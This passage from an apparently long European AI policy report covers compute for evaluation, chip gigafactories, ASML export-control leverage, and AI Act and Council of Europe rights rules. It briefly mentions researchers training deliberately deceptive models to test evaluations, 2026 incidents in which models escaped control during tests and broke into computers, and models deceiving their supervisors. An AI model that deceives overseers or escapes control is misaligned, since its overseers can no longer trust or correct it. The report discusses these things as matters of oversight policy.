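Evaluating a model is cheap. Suppose evaluators ran 141,000 tests, as many as Anthropic reviewed after its incidents, and the model processed a million tokens in each. For a model with 200 billion active parameters, this would take about 160,000 chip-hours if chips answering questions reached only a tenth of their theoretical speed. Evaluators might also retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, which would add about 700,000 chip-hours if they used a generous 10^24 FLOP. At €1.40 per chip-hour,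 all of this would cost about €1.2 million.

If the AI Office tests a model away from the developer's servers, it needs a secure place to run it. A supercomputer shared by hundreds of research groups is a poor choice, because hostile governments would like to steal the model's files. A separate, well-guarded cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about €12 million a year at the same price. The AI Office's shortage of qualified staff, which gigafactories would not fix, seems a much greater obstacle than a shortage of compute.

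Safety research needs more compute, because some of it involves training models. Researchers may deliberately train a deceptive model to see whether tests can expose it. The programme in the table could complete a dozen training runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year, though much useful work on smaller open-weight models needs only a few dozen chips. Public compute could make a real difference to safety research, since academic researchers rarely have 10,000 chips and otherwise depend on the companies whose models they study. EuroHPC could start before any gigafactory opens by giving safety research a standing share of the AI factories. Year-long allocations from a first-come queue and six-month reviews are poorly suited to a field that changes this quickly.

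For public services, the purpose of the computing capacity is to keep hospitals, tax offices and ministries working if a foreign supplier withdraws. The estimate assumes that each employee's assistant processes 100,000 tokens during an eight-hour working day, on an open-weight model with 100 billion active parameters. Restricting the service to a million people in essential jobs would cut the need to about 7,000 chips, which an AI factory could supply. Software agents that work unsupervised for hours would raise the need steeply. A government would have to reserve the capacity in advance, because every other customer would want it too in a crisis. A long contract for computing time is a good way to do this. The government would also need a model that it could legally and technically run itself.

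Of the four uses, only training a rival model needs a full large gigafactory, and a European laboratory would need the site for much longer than the 145 days of a single run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other work, not for the final training runs of released models. The laboratory would have to compete with paying customers for the site, and the resulting model would be the size of Grok 4 about four years after Grok 4.

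So the two uses most closely tied to the AI Act, evaluation and safety research, need the least compute. The gigafactories matter for governance mainly as a backup in case Europe loses access to foreign services, and they could serve as one only if governments reserved capacity for that purpose.

### Whether the sites will find customers

The consortium has to sell whatever computing time EuroHPC and the member states do not buy. With two thirds of a 100,000-chip site to sell at €1.40 per chip per hour, it would take in about €800 million a year if every chip were always rented. Seven full sites would have to sell nearly €5 billion of computing time a year.

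Three participants in the application process told Reporter that companies' early enthusiasm has turned to scepticism. They believe that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also object to a requirement to divide capacity equally between training models and running them, since they estimate that about 70 per cent of demand is for running models. The participants are anonymous and would benefit from easier terms, but their argument is plausible because most European firms adapt or use existing models, which does not require tens of thousands of chips.

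Virkkunen points to the response to the Commission's first call for ideas in 2025, which drew 77 proposals for 60 locations when the Commission had expected four or five proposals. The proposals did not commit anyone to spend money, and data centre developers have good reason to submit them when a subsidy may be available. The repeated extensions suggest that financing is harder to find than sites.

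There is probably enough demand for running models. Chips have been scarce worldwide, so a site that could sell most of its capacity for that purpose should find buyers, although they might prefer a cheaper or more familiar American cloud. The equal division therefore looks like a mistake, at least in the early years. Relaxing it would help the consortia financially but leave less capacity for training, which was much of the reason for building such large sites.

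American hyperscalers could also fill the empty capacity. Under the terms in EuroHPC's June slides, a consortium may take on a hyperscaler as an anchor customer that controls its own part of the site. In March, the European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter for more than 3,000 European AI companies, had asked EuroHPC to exclude consortia dominated by hyperscalers and to reserve capacity for European users. The rule that an EU-controlled company must lead each consortium partly meets the first request. Reserving capacity matters more for sovereignty, because a gigafactory with Microsoft as its main tenant would increase the compute located in Europe but leave European customers dependent on Microsoft.

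If a gigafactory attracts too few customers, its investors lose money first, because EuroHPC pays only for computing time delivered. This would protect taxpayers fairly well, but public users such as hospitals could still lose their service if the consortium went bankrupt, much as they could if a foreign government cut off access to an American cloud. Under the June plans, a body of Commission and national officials would monitor each site's finances and approve major changes in ownership, which might give officials time to find a new operator.

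## Europe's hold on chip-making equipment

The gigafactories will run mostly on American processors, but nobody can make those processors without ASML's lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. This gives ASML control of a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that withholding it stops everyone downstream. Negele and colleagues note that some analysts consider it the most important chokepoint in the chip industry.

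ASML holds a chokepoint because its customers have no other supplier, but a government can use it only if it has legal power over the company, accepts the losses from stopping sales, and demands something the other side would rather concede than lose the machines. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman made a similar point in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), arguing that only states with jurisdiction over a network's central firms, and with institutions able to direct them, can turn dependence into pressure. A firm's headquarters do not determine who has that power. SWIFT, which carries payment messages between the world's banks, is a Belgian company, yet in 2018 it cut off Iranian banks under pressure from American sanctions that the EU opposed.

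### How the machines work and who supplies them

The finest line a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics can gather:

smallest line ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The factor k depends on the manufacturing process and is seldom much below 0.3. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which have a film of water between the lens and the silicon wafer, use 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, so they print lines of about 43 nanometres in one exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, so they print lines of about 12 nanometres.

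A chipmaker without EUV can still print finer lines by splitting one layer of the pattern into several and exposing them in turn, but each extra exposure takes time and adds errors. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes Huawei's AI processors this way. According to industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, about 40 per cent of the chips are usable, compared with the usual 80, so SMIC needs about twice as many wafers for the same number of good chips.

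Two German companies supply much of an EUV machine. Trumpf makes the laser that hits droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 a second, and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Glass and air absorb that light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. Zeiss polishes these mirrors until they are smooth to less than the width of an atom. At imec, a Belgian research centre, chipmakers develop manufacturing processes on ASML's newest machines years before they use them in a factory.

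EUV machines are slow to copy because a rival would need the suppliers as well as the design. The laser alone has 457,329 parts, according to Negele and colleagues. Nikon and Canon both failed to build EUV machines after spending billions. ASML joined EUV research in the late 1990s, and its customers began mass production with the machines only around 2019. HotNews.ro's *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa* reports that each machine takes months to assemble and costs from $200 million to more than $400 million.

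### The argument for leverage

The case that Europe could use ASML to influence frontier AI rests on four premises:

1. Nobody makes advanced AI chips without European equipment.
2. European governments could withhold that equipment or attach conditions to it.
3. The other side would believe the threat.
4. It would change its behaviour instead of putting up with the loss or finding another supplier.

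All four have to be true. If each independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 24 per cent.

Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's levers give it limited influence but are still worth having. They give four reasons for the limits in ASML's case: the company relies on American technology and staff; Europe depends on the United States for security, cloud services and energy; China could retaliate and speed up its own toolmaking; and national governments control export licences. In giving these reasons, they do not dispute that chipmakers need the machines.

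### Whether AI chips need European equipment

This premise is the strongest. Negele and colleagues find that every advanced AI chip depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, with the partial exception of Huawei's. Those chips still rely on Europe, because SMIC prints them on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, most of which are made by the Dutch company ASML.

Withholding chip-making equipment slows the growth of compute but does not reduce the existing stock. If ASML closed tomorrow, data centres would go on using the chips they already have, and chipmakers would go on using the machines they own until those broke down.

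Chinese companies are working on replacements. According to Negele and colleagues, SMIC is testing a DUV machine from the Shanghai start-up Yuliangsheng, and SiCarrier is pursuing EUV under the code name "Mount Everest". Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. That figure covers every kind of tool, so it probably overstates China's progress in lithography, where it is furthest behind.

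In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied it, as Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. The claim is hard to judge without public evidence, but an EUV machine is the size of a bus and needs constant attention from its maker, so a smuggled one would be difficult to run for long.

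### Whether Europe could withhold it

The Netherlands has already withheld ASML's best machines from China, each time at Washington's urging. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the partisan newsletter amuse on X, which wants Trump to keep a free hand, describes how this began. An EUV machine for a Chinese customer contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale under the rules of the time. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, whose government saw an American intelligence assessment and let the export licence lapse. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) also attributes the 2019 decision to American pressure.

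| Date | Restriction on sales to China | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No EUV machines | Dutch government, after American lobbying |
| 2023 | Licences for the most advanced DUV immersion machines | Dutch government, after American lobbying |
| September 2024 | Licensing of two older immersion models passes from Washington to The Hague | Dutch government, which had updated its rules |
| 2026 (pending) | MATCH Act: all DUV immersion machines, and licences for servicing | US Congress, if allies do not act themselves |

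In January 2024 ASML said it expected no export licences that year for its NXT:2000 and later immersion machines, and that the 2023 rules would cut its Chinese equipment sales by 10 to 15 per cent, according to Mint's *US-China tech war*.

No European government has withheld chip-making equipment against Washington's wishes, and American law would make that difficult. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with specified American technology. Washington could also stop exports from Cymer, the San Diego division where ASML develops the light source for its EUV machines. The Dutch government could still refuse export licences, but ASML would soon have few new EUV machines to sell.

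Licensing is also national. The EU has common rules on exports with military uses, but the Dutch government decides on ASML's machines and the German government on what Zeiss and Trumpf send abroad. Negele and colleagues worry that this division prevents quick action, and cite the export licences that the Pegasus spyware received despite a ban. The division matters less for lithography, since one government licenses the only EUV supplier. The greater difficulty is that the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, has to withstand American or Chinese pressure over a decision that affects all of Europe.

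### The MATCH Act

Washington is now trying to take more of the decision for itself. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). The government could extend the deadline by up to 90 days. If an ally still did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to control the foreign equipment directly.

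Dutch ministers went to Washington twice in the first half of the year to oppose the US chip export control bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). On 30 November the EU's trade ministers raised the issue with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". According to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*, France's trade minister said the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt European companies, but did not say what it would be.

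The objections led to one change in the bill. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, companies would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned them from doing so. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The defence bill had not yet passed, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

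The bill would reduce Europe's bargaining power as well as its sales. Washington currently needs Dutch consent for many of the controls it wants on China, and The Hague could ask for something in return, such as assured access to American chips and models. If Congress orders the Commerce Department to act without that consent, the Dutch would have less leverage. They would still have some, since the bill's sponsors put negotiation first, presumably because controls work better when the Dutch authorities also enforce them.

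### Whether anyone would believe the threat

ASML sells almost nothing in Europe, so any embargo would cut off its own customers abroad. *ASML Aktie* (2026), a German investors' page, lists China at 29.1 per cent of ASML's revenue, Taiwan at 25.5, South Korea at 25 and the United States at 12.5. The page does not date these figures, but its share for China matches ASML's own figure for 2025. China's share fell to 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Refusing to sell to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would cost ASML over 60 per cent of its sales, which fund the research that keeps it ahead.

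By comparison, ASML could bear losing part of the Chinese market. *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik* reports that a complete ban on immersion machines there would put 16 per cent of revenue at risk according to Bernstein, while JPMorgan expects an effect of about 10 per cent. At ASML's third-quarter 2026 revenue, that is between €1.2 billion and €1.9 billion a quarter. ASML expects demand to exceed its production in 2027 and 2028, so it could sell some of the affected capacity elsewhere.

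Retaliation could do much more damage. Negele and colleagues see a kind of mutual deterrence between Europe and the United States, since each could seriously harm the other. But the American measures would take effect faster. In March 2025, Washington suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine within days of a quarrel, and it could halt chip exports or cloud services almost as quickly.

The Netherlands has experienced Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers warned of stoppages, and the government suspended the order in November. The Dutch trade minister sees no sign of retaliation over the MATCH Act because Beijing blames Washington for it. Europe would not have that protection if it set a condition of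 its own.

### Whether the target would give way

The controls on China have held back its production of advanced AI chips. Huawei made about 200,000 in 2025, whereas Chinese firms had imported about a million American ones the year before, according to Negele and colleagues. But this delay has not led Beijing to change its AI policy to regain access to the chip-making machines. Instead, it has paid for substitutes and stockpiled equipment. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, and Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

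Opponents of tighter controls argue that they would speed up China's push for self-sufficiency. Negele and colleagues mention the reply that self-sufficiency already dominates Chinese chip policy, which leaves little room to go faster. This seems partly right. China has the money and political will, but a chipmaker that can still buy from ASML has little reason to use a worse domestic machine, and toolmakers improve their products by working with such customers.

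### A thought experiment: no agreement, no servicing

The Dutch government, with the EU's support, could announce that ASML may service machines in advanced chip factories only if the United States and China sign a safety agreement with inspections of their largest training runs. Conditions on servicing are stronger than conditions on sales because they reach machines that customers already own. Both governments might still refuse to sign.

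| Time after the refusal | What happens | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Shares fall; Washington bars Cymer's exports and threatens chip and cloud supplies | ASML, European companies and public services, investors everywhere |
| Weeks to months | Factories use up spare parts and machines stand idle for longer | ASML; chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States |
| 6 to 12 months | Chips become scarce and AI companies outbid other buyers | Makers and buyers of phones, computers and cars |
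| 12 to 18 months | The share of usable chips falls noticeably | AI developers; Chinese chipmakers, unless their stocks last |

The last row relies on an estimate in IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) that chip yields would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. EUV machines probably need more maintenance than the DUV machines in China, so yields might fall sooner at the factories that supply American developers. Services make up a quarter of ASML's revenue, about €2.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and nearly all of that would be at risk from the start.

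The United States and China, the two governments Europe wanted to persuade, would therefore feel the embargo's physical effects late. If chip output held up for 18 months and world compute kept doubling every nine months, developers would have four times today's capacity before the embargo took full effect. Taiwan and South Korea would suffer much earlier, but neither could commit the United States or China to the agreement.

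Financial markets would react well before chip factories did. Nvidia's share price would probably fall on the day of the announcement, and American presidents pay attention to that. But the fall would also give Washington a reason to retaliate hard immediately, when the Dutch government would be most exposed. The Dutch government would have to hold out for a year or more while its own voters suffered the consequences.

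If ASML stopped servicing its machines, China would lose less than the United States in the short run because it has no EUV machines to maintain. China might even gain. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist cited by Hindustan Times, expects that ASML's machines in China would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a local company that could hire ASML's Chinese staff and take the machines apart. Europe would then have lost its advantage permanently and could not make the threat again.

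The threat is more believable if China alone refuses to sign, since Washington already wants to restrict servicing there, though Europe would then add little to American policy. If the United States alone refused, Europe would have to cut off TSMC, which Negele and colleagues present only as an extreme scenario and do not recommend.

The Dutch government might do better with a smaller demand, such as requiring chipmakers to record where finished AI chips go as a condition of buying ASML's machines. While ASML has more orders than it can fill, it loses little by making one chipmaker wait, because another will take the machine. Washington would have less reason to object, because Congress is considering a similar requirement to track exported AI chips in the Chip Security Act. The records would help to trace compute, but they would not make any developer stop a dangerous training run.

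### Chips Act 2.0

Europe's position would be stronger if it depended less on foreign chips. The first European Chips Act, in force since 2023, aimed to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030. The share is still under 10 per cent, and the EU relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including those for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026).

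In June 2026 the Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0, which puts more emphasis on creating demand for European chips. It would also support chip design, speed up factory permits, and strengthen the monitoring of shortages. The proposal would not change who licenses ASML's exports. New factories could make Europe less vulnerable to a cut-off of chips, but an advanced plant takes years to build and would need American tools and design software as well as Dutch machines.

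## European ethical standards and fundamental rights

Europe's ethical standards have force where a European law backs them, and otherwise only if foreign governments and developers choose to adopt them. ASML's customers accept European conditions because they cannot buy the machines anywhere else, but nobody abroad needs Europe's ethical standards in the same way.

"Ethical standards" can mean four different things:

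- Principles are broad commitments, such as fairness, that no court enforces.
- Legal rights are claims that a person can bring before a judge, such as the rights to privacy and non-discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
- Technical standards turn a duty into steps that an auditor can check, such as what a log file has to record.
- Values trained into a model are the habits its developer gives it, usually by writing down how it should behave and rewarding answers that fit.

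A model can do well on one of these standards and badly on another. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to speak respectfully about every ethnic group but break privacy law while collecting the training data.

### From principles to a prohibition

In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which are not binding and call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists their four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven practical requirements. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote afterwards that members from industry had opposed the term "red lines" for uses that Europe should never allow, and that it had disappeared from the text. One of the red lines he wanted was the scoring of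 citizens by the state, and the AI Act banned social scoring in 2024.

Most of the seven requirements became duties for high-risk AI systems, which the AI Omnibus has postponed to December 2027 at the earliest.

| Requirement in 2019 | Duty for high-risk systems in the AI Act | What a technical standard has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to override or stop the system | How fast a stop has to work |
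| Technical robustness and safety | Suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Which tests to run, on which data |
| Privacy and data governance | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | Which population the data should represent |
| Transparency | Logs, and clear instructions for users | What a log has to record |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data | Which measure of bias to use |
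| Environmental and societal wellbeing | None, only voluntary codes | Nothing |
| Accountability | Documentation and a quality-management system | Who in the company answers for what |

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act also banned four practices: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some live facial recognition by police. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important part in defending fundamental rights during the negotiations. The final Act has eight bans. The additions include emotion recognition at work and in schools, and Article 5 also forbids using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The maximum fine for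 breaking them is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The ban on facial recognition shows how precisely a principle must be defined before a court can apply it. Police may not use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by briefly postponing the comparison. SAIG summarises the three exceptions, which allow police to search for missing people and victims of serious crimes, to prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects. Under Article 5, the exception for suspects covers only listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

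Even then, police can use the technology only in countries that have passed a law allowing it. They must first assess its effect on fundamental rights and get permission from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can request permission up to 24 hours after they start. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk, or shops' scanning of customers, which falls under data-protection law.

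A rough calculation shows why legislators worried about scanning whole crowds. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and the system wrongly matches one in a thousand of them with a wanted person, producing 100 false alarms. If five wanted people also pass through and the system recognises four, about 96 per cent of its alerts concern innocent people. A more accurate system would raise fewer false alarms but would make it easier to track everybody, so greater accuracy alone would not resolve the concern.

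The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), stated that its amendments would not change the AI Act's impact on fundamental rights because the requirements stayed the same. That is hard to accept for the high-risk duties, because they will apply later. Discrimination and privacy law will still protect someone rejected by a recruitment tool in mid-2027, but the tool's maker will not yet have had to check its data for bias.

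### Who writes the technical standards

The Commission cited the lack of technical standards as a reason for the delay. It had asked two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee, JTC 21, does the drafting. The associations' members are national standards bodies, including the UK's, even though the UK has left the EU.

A standard becomes "harmonised" when the Commission has checked it against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it then has a presumption of conformity, as the European Commission explains, so regulators must assume that the company meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. As with the Code of Practice, a company that does not follow the standards must justify its own method. Makers of most listed high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, assess their own compliance without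 an outside auditor, so the standard will often be the only detailed test of their product.

CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and then aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* (2026). Adam Leon Smith, who writes on AI standards, blames the complexity of the work, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements in the Act that no existing international standard covers. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, they would publish it without the usual final vote and address any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members worried about consensus, partly because a smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts. Even if a consumer or civil-rights group's objection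 to a draft were accepted, the disputed text could therefore remain in use for years.

The first of these standards, on quality management, was ready in July 2026 and enters into force on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has listed it.

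Critics object that committees full of industry engineers decide questions about rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman has also received a complaint about AI standardisation from someone who had asked the Commission about the transparency of the process and the range of experts on the committee. Companies have an advantage because they can pay staff to attend years of meetings.

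A committee that chose one measure of bias for a standard would be taking a position on what equality means. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A screening tool passes 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones, whatever their sex, so it passes 45 men and 31 women. The tool is fair if fairness means equal error rates for both groups, but not if it means equal pass rates, since women pass at about two thirds of the rate of men. When the groups contain different shares of qualified people, a tool can satisfy both measures only if it passes qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, which makes it useless for choosing between them.

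The committee can avoid this by requiring companies to calculate and report both figures, leaving courts to decide which gap is unlawful. That seems the better course, though it gives companies less certainty. Measuring bias also creates a conflict between non-discrimination and data protection, because a company can't check for ethnic bias without knowing applicants' ethnicity, which data-protection law normally forbids it to process. The Omnibus proposal widened an exception for such checks.

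### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI and human rights. Its Framework Convention binds states and places no duties directly on companies. A state that joins must ensure that its public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, require risk assessments, set up independent oversight, and consider banning uses it regards as incompatible with human rights.

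For private companies, a state can either apply the treaty's main principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply them, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply them through the AI Act, so ratifying the treaty adds little for companies in Europe. According to the official explanatory report, the treaty creates no new human rights and states may rely on existing laws. A country with good general laws on privacy and discrimination might therefore join without changing much.

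The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI excludes national defence and does not oblige states to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a blanket exemption. That is slightly too strong, because these activities must still respect international human rights law, though that obligation predates the treaty. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effect. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had asked for narrower security exemptions and full application to private companies, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

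The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. The others are 15 European states outside the EU, plus the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. China has not signed. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe and none of its 27 states has signed separately, so the three member ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, the UK or Ukraine.

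Governments may be slow to ratify the treaty simply because ratification requires parliamentary votes and legal reviews. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests that some are also wary of the conference of member states that the treaty would create. The conference could not punish anyone, but it would interpret the treaty and build shared expectations. The article quotes the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. The United States signed under Biden, and ratification under Trump seems very unlikely.

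### European, Chinese and American values

The stated values of Europe, the United States and China overlap a good deal. China's rules on generative AI require providers to prevent discrimination, and its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for privacy, fairness and human control. In the United States, the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* called for safe systems, privacy, explanations, a human alternative and protection from discrimination, principles close to those in the 2019 Guidelines. The *Blueprint* was never binding, and the Trump administration has since taken a different direction.

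| Question | European Union | China | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in a model's answers | No required set of values | Must uphold "core socialist values" | Agencies should buy models free of ideological bias |
| Unintended discrimination | Unlawful unless justified | Providers must prevent discrimination | Agencies told in 2025 to give such cases low priority |
| Live facial recognition by police | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed for public security | No general law; some cities restrict it |
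| Severe risks | Duties for systemic-risk models | Official safety framework covers loss of control | Voluntary testing for cyber and weapons risks |

The sharpest conflict is over speech. Training a model to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen killings would satisfy Chinese censors but would be hard to reconcile with European ideas of free expression. American officials also see European rules on online content as censorship, though those rules target illegal material and give a right of appeal to the courts. EU law barely addresses which opinions a model should express. Developers decide that, and most of them are American or Chinese. Anthropic drew partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights for the principles it published for Claude in 2023, so rights documents can shape a model's behaviour without a regulator's involvement.

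Written values are a poor guide to practice, most obviously on privacy in China. Still, Europe, the United States and China disagree most about speech, equality and surveillance, and least about keeping powerful AI under human control and away from weapon makers. European diplomats trying to agree on safety rules with Beijing would probably do better to focus on those last two aims and discuss the other issues separately.

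### Rights protection and frontier safety

Most rights law concerns what a deployed system does to a particular person. Checking a recruitment tool for bias does not show whether a model can help make a pathogen, and a ban on live facial recognition would not have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face. However, some of the rules are relevant to catastrophic risks.

The AI Act's human oversight rules require that people can interpret a high-risk system's output and stop the system. Engineers would want the same abilities for a model that might escape control. But the rules cover products such as recruitment tools, and most coding agents are not classed as high-risk. Human oversight also requires a person who can keep up with the system. If an agent acts every five seconds and a reviewer needs a minute to check each action, one agent would need 12 reviewers. Oversight at that speed depends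 on monitoring software and automatic limits.

The AI Act bans AI systems that use deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban covers a system's effect as well as its purpose, so a provider can break it unintentionally. Harmful manipulation is also one of the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must assess in their most advanced models. Rights lawyers and safety researchers share an interest in preventing manipulation, since a model that is good at deceiving customers may also be good at deceiving the people who supervise it.

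The Framework Convention exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. This exception for human rights is broader than the AI Act's, which applies only to tests "in real world conditions". A test that lets a model into a stranger's computers could easily expose personal data, so the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic would fit the treaty's wording better than the Act's. The treaty also encourages its members to share information about risks that arise in research. Both provisions would matter more if the United States ratified the treaty.

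**Surveillance and repression.** Some researchers count the use of AI to seize or entrench political power among the catastrophic risks, and rights law addresses this directly. But the AI Act and the treaty both make exceptions for national security, which a repressive government would cite as its justification.

Those who think the two agendas compete argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. In *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Csernatoni (2024) asked whose interests such narratives serve, wanted policy to concentrate on tangible risks, and wrote that the claim of existential risk needed more concrete evidence. The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence that developers can lose control of a model during a test, but they are a long way from showing that humanity could die out.

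Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the argument that warnings about existential risk distract from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophe worried more about catastrophe, but no less about bias or misinformation. The experiments measured public concern, so they can't show how ministers divide a budget or a negotiator's time.

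The rules themselves provide better evidence of competition. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission includes threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. The Code, however, requires developers to address only four risks for every such model, and threats to fundamental rights are not among them. Developers need only consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. Campaigners protested against this during drafting. The AI Omnibus then postponed most duties that protect people from biased or inaccurate systems. It did not postpone the duties on frontier models, although the companies that campaigned for delay wanted both paused.

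Safety and privacy can conflict directly. To catch a user planning a cyberattack, a developer has to monitor conversations, including those of people asking about their health or marriage. European privacy law allows some monitoring if the developer can show that it is necessary and proportionate. This requirement slows safety work a little but makes customers less afraid that a safety team is reading everything they type.

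One argument that the agendas support each other is that they share methods. Inspectors who can demand documents, run tests and protect whistleblowers can look for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, even if the tests differ. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that people worried about present harms and people worried about long-term harms could agree on many policies without agreeing on the reasons. The AI Act is a fairly good example. The Council and the Parliament added the duties for general-purpose models to a draft about products, safety and rights, and the Parliament passed the whole law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. A separate bill on frontier models would have needed its own majority at a time when France, Germany and Italy had been arguing that developers should regulate themselves.

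## Whether a European frontier programme would worsen the race

In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted light rules for frontier models, partly because they hoped that Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha would soon build them. But a new laboratory near the frontier might push other laboratories to take less care, and Europe's industrial policy would then undo some of the benefit of its safety rules.

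### What makes it a race

A technology race is a contest in which finishing first brings much greater rewards than finishing second, and taking precautions slows a competitor down. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early mathematical model of competition in AI, assumes that careful developers bear an extra cost and move one step per round, while developers who skip precautions move faster. If a product takes 12 steps, a careful developer finishes in 12 rounds, and a reckless one moving 1.5 steps per round finishes in 8.

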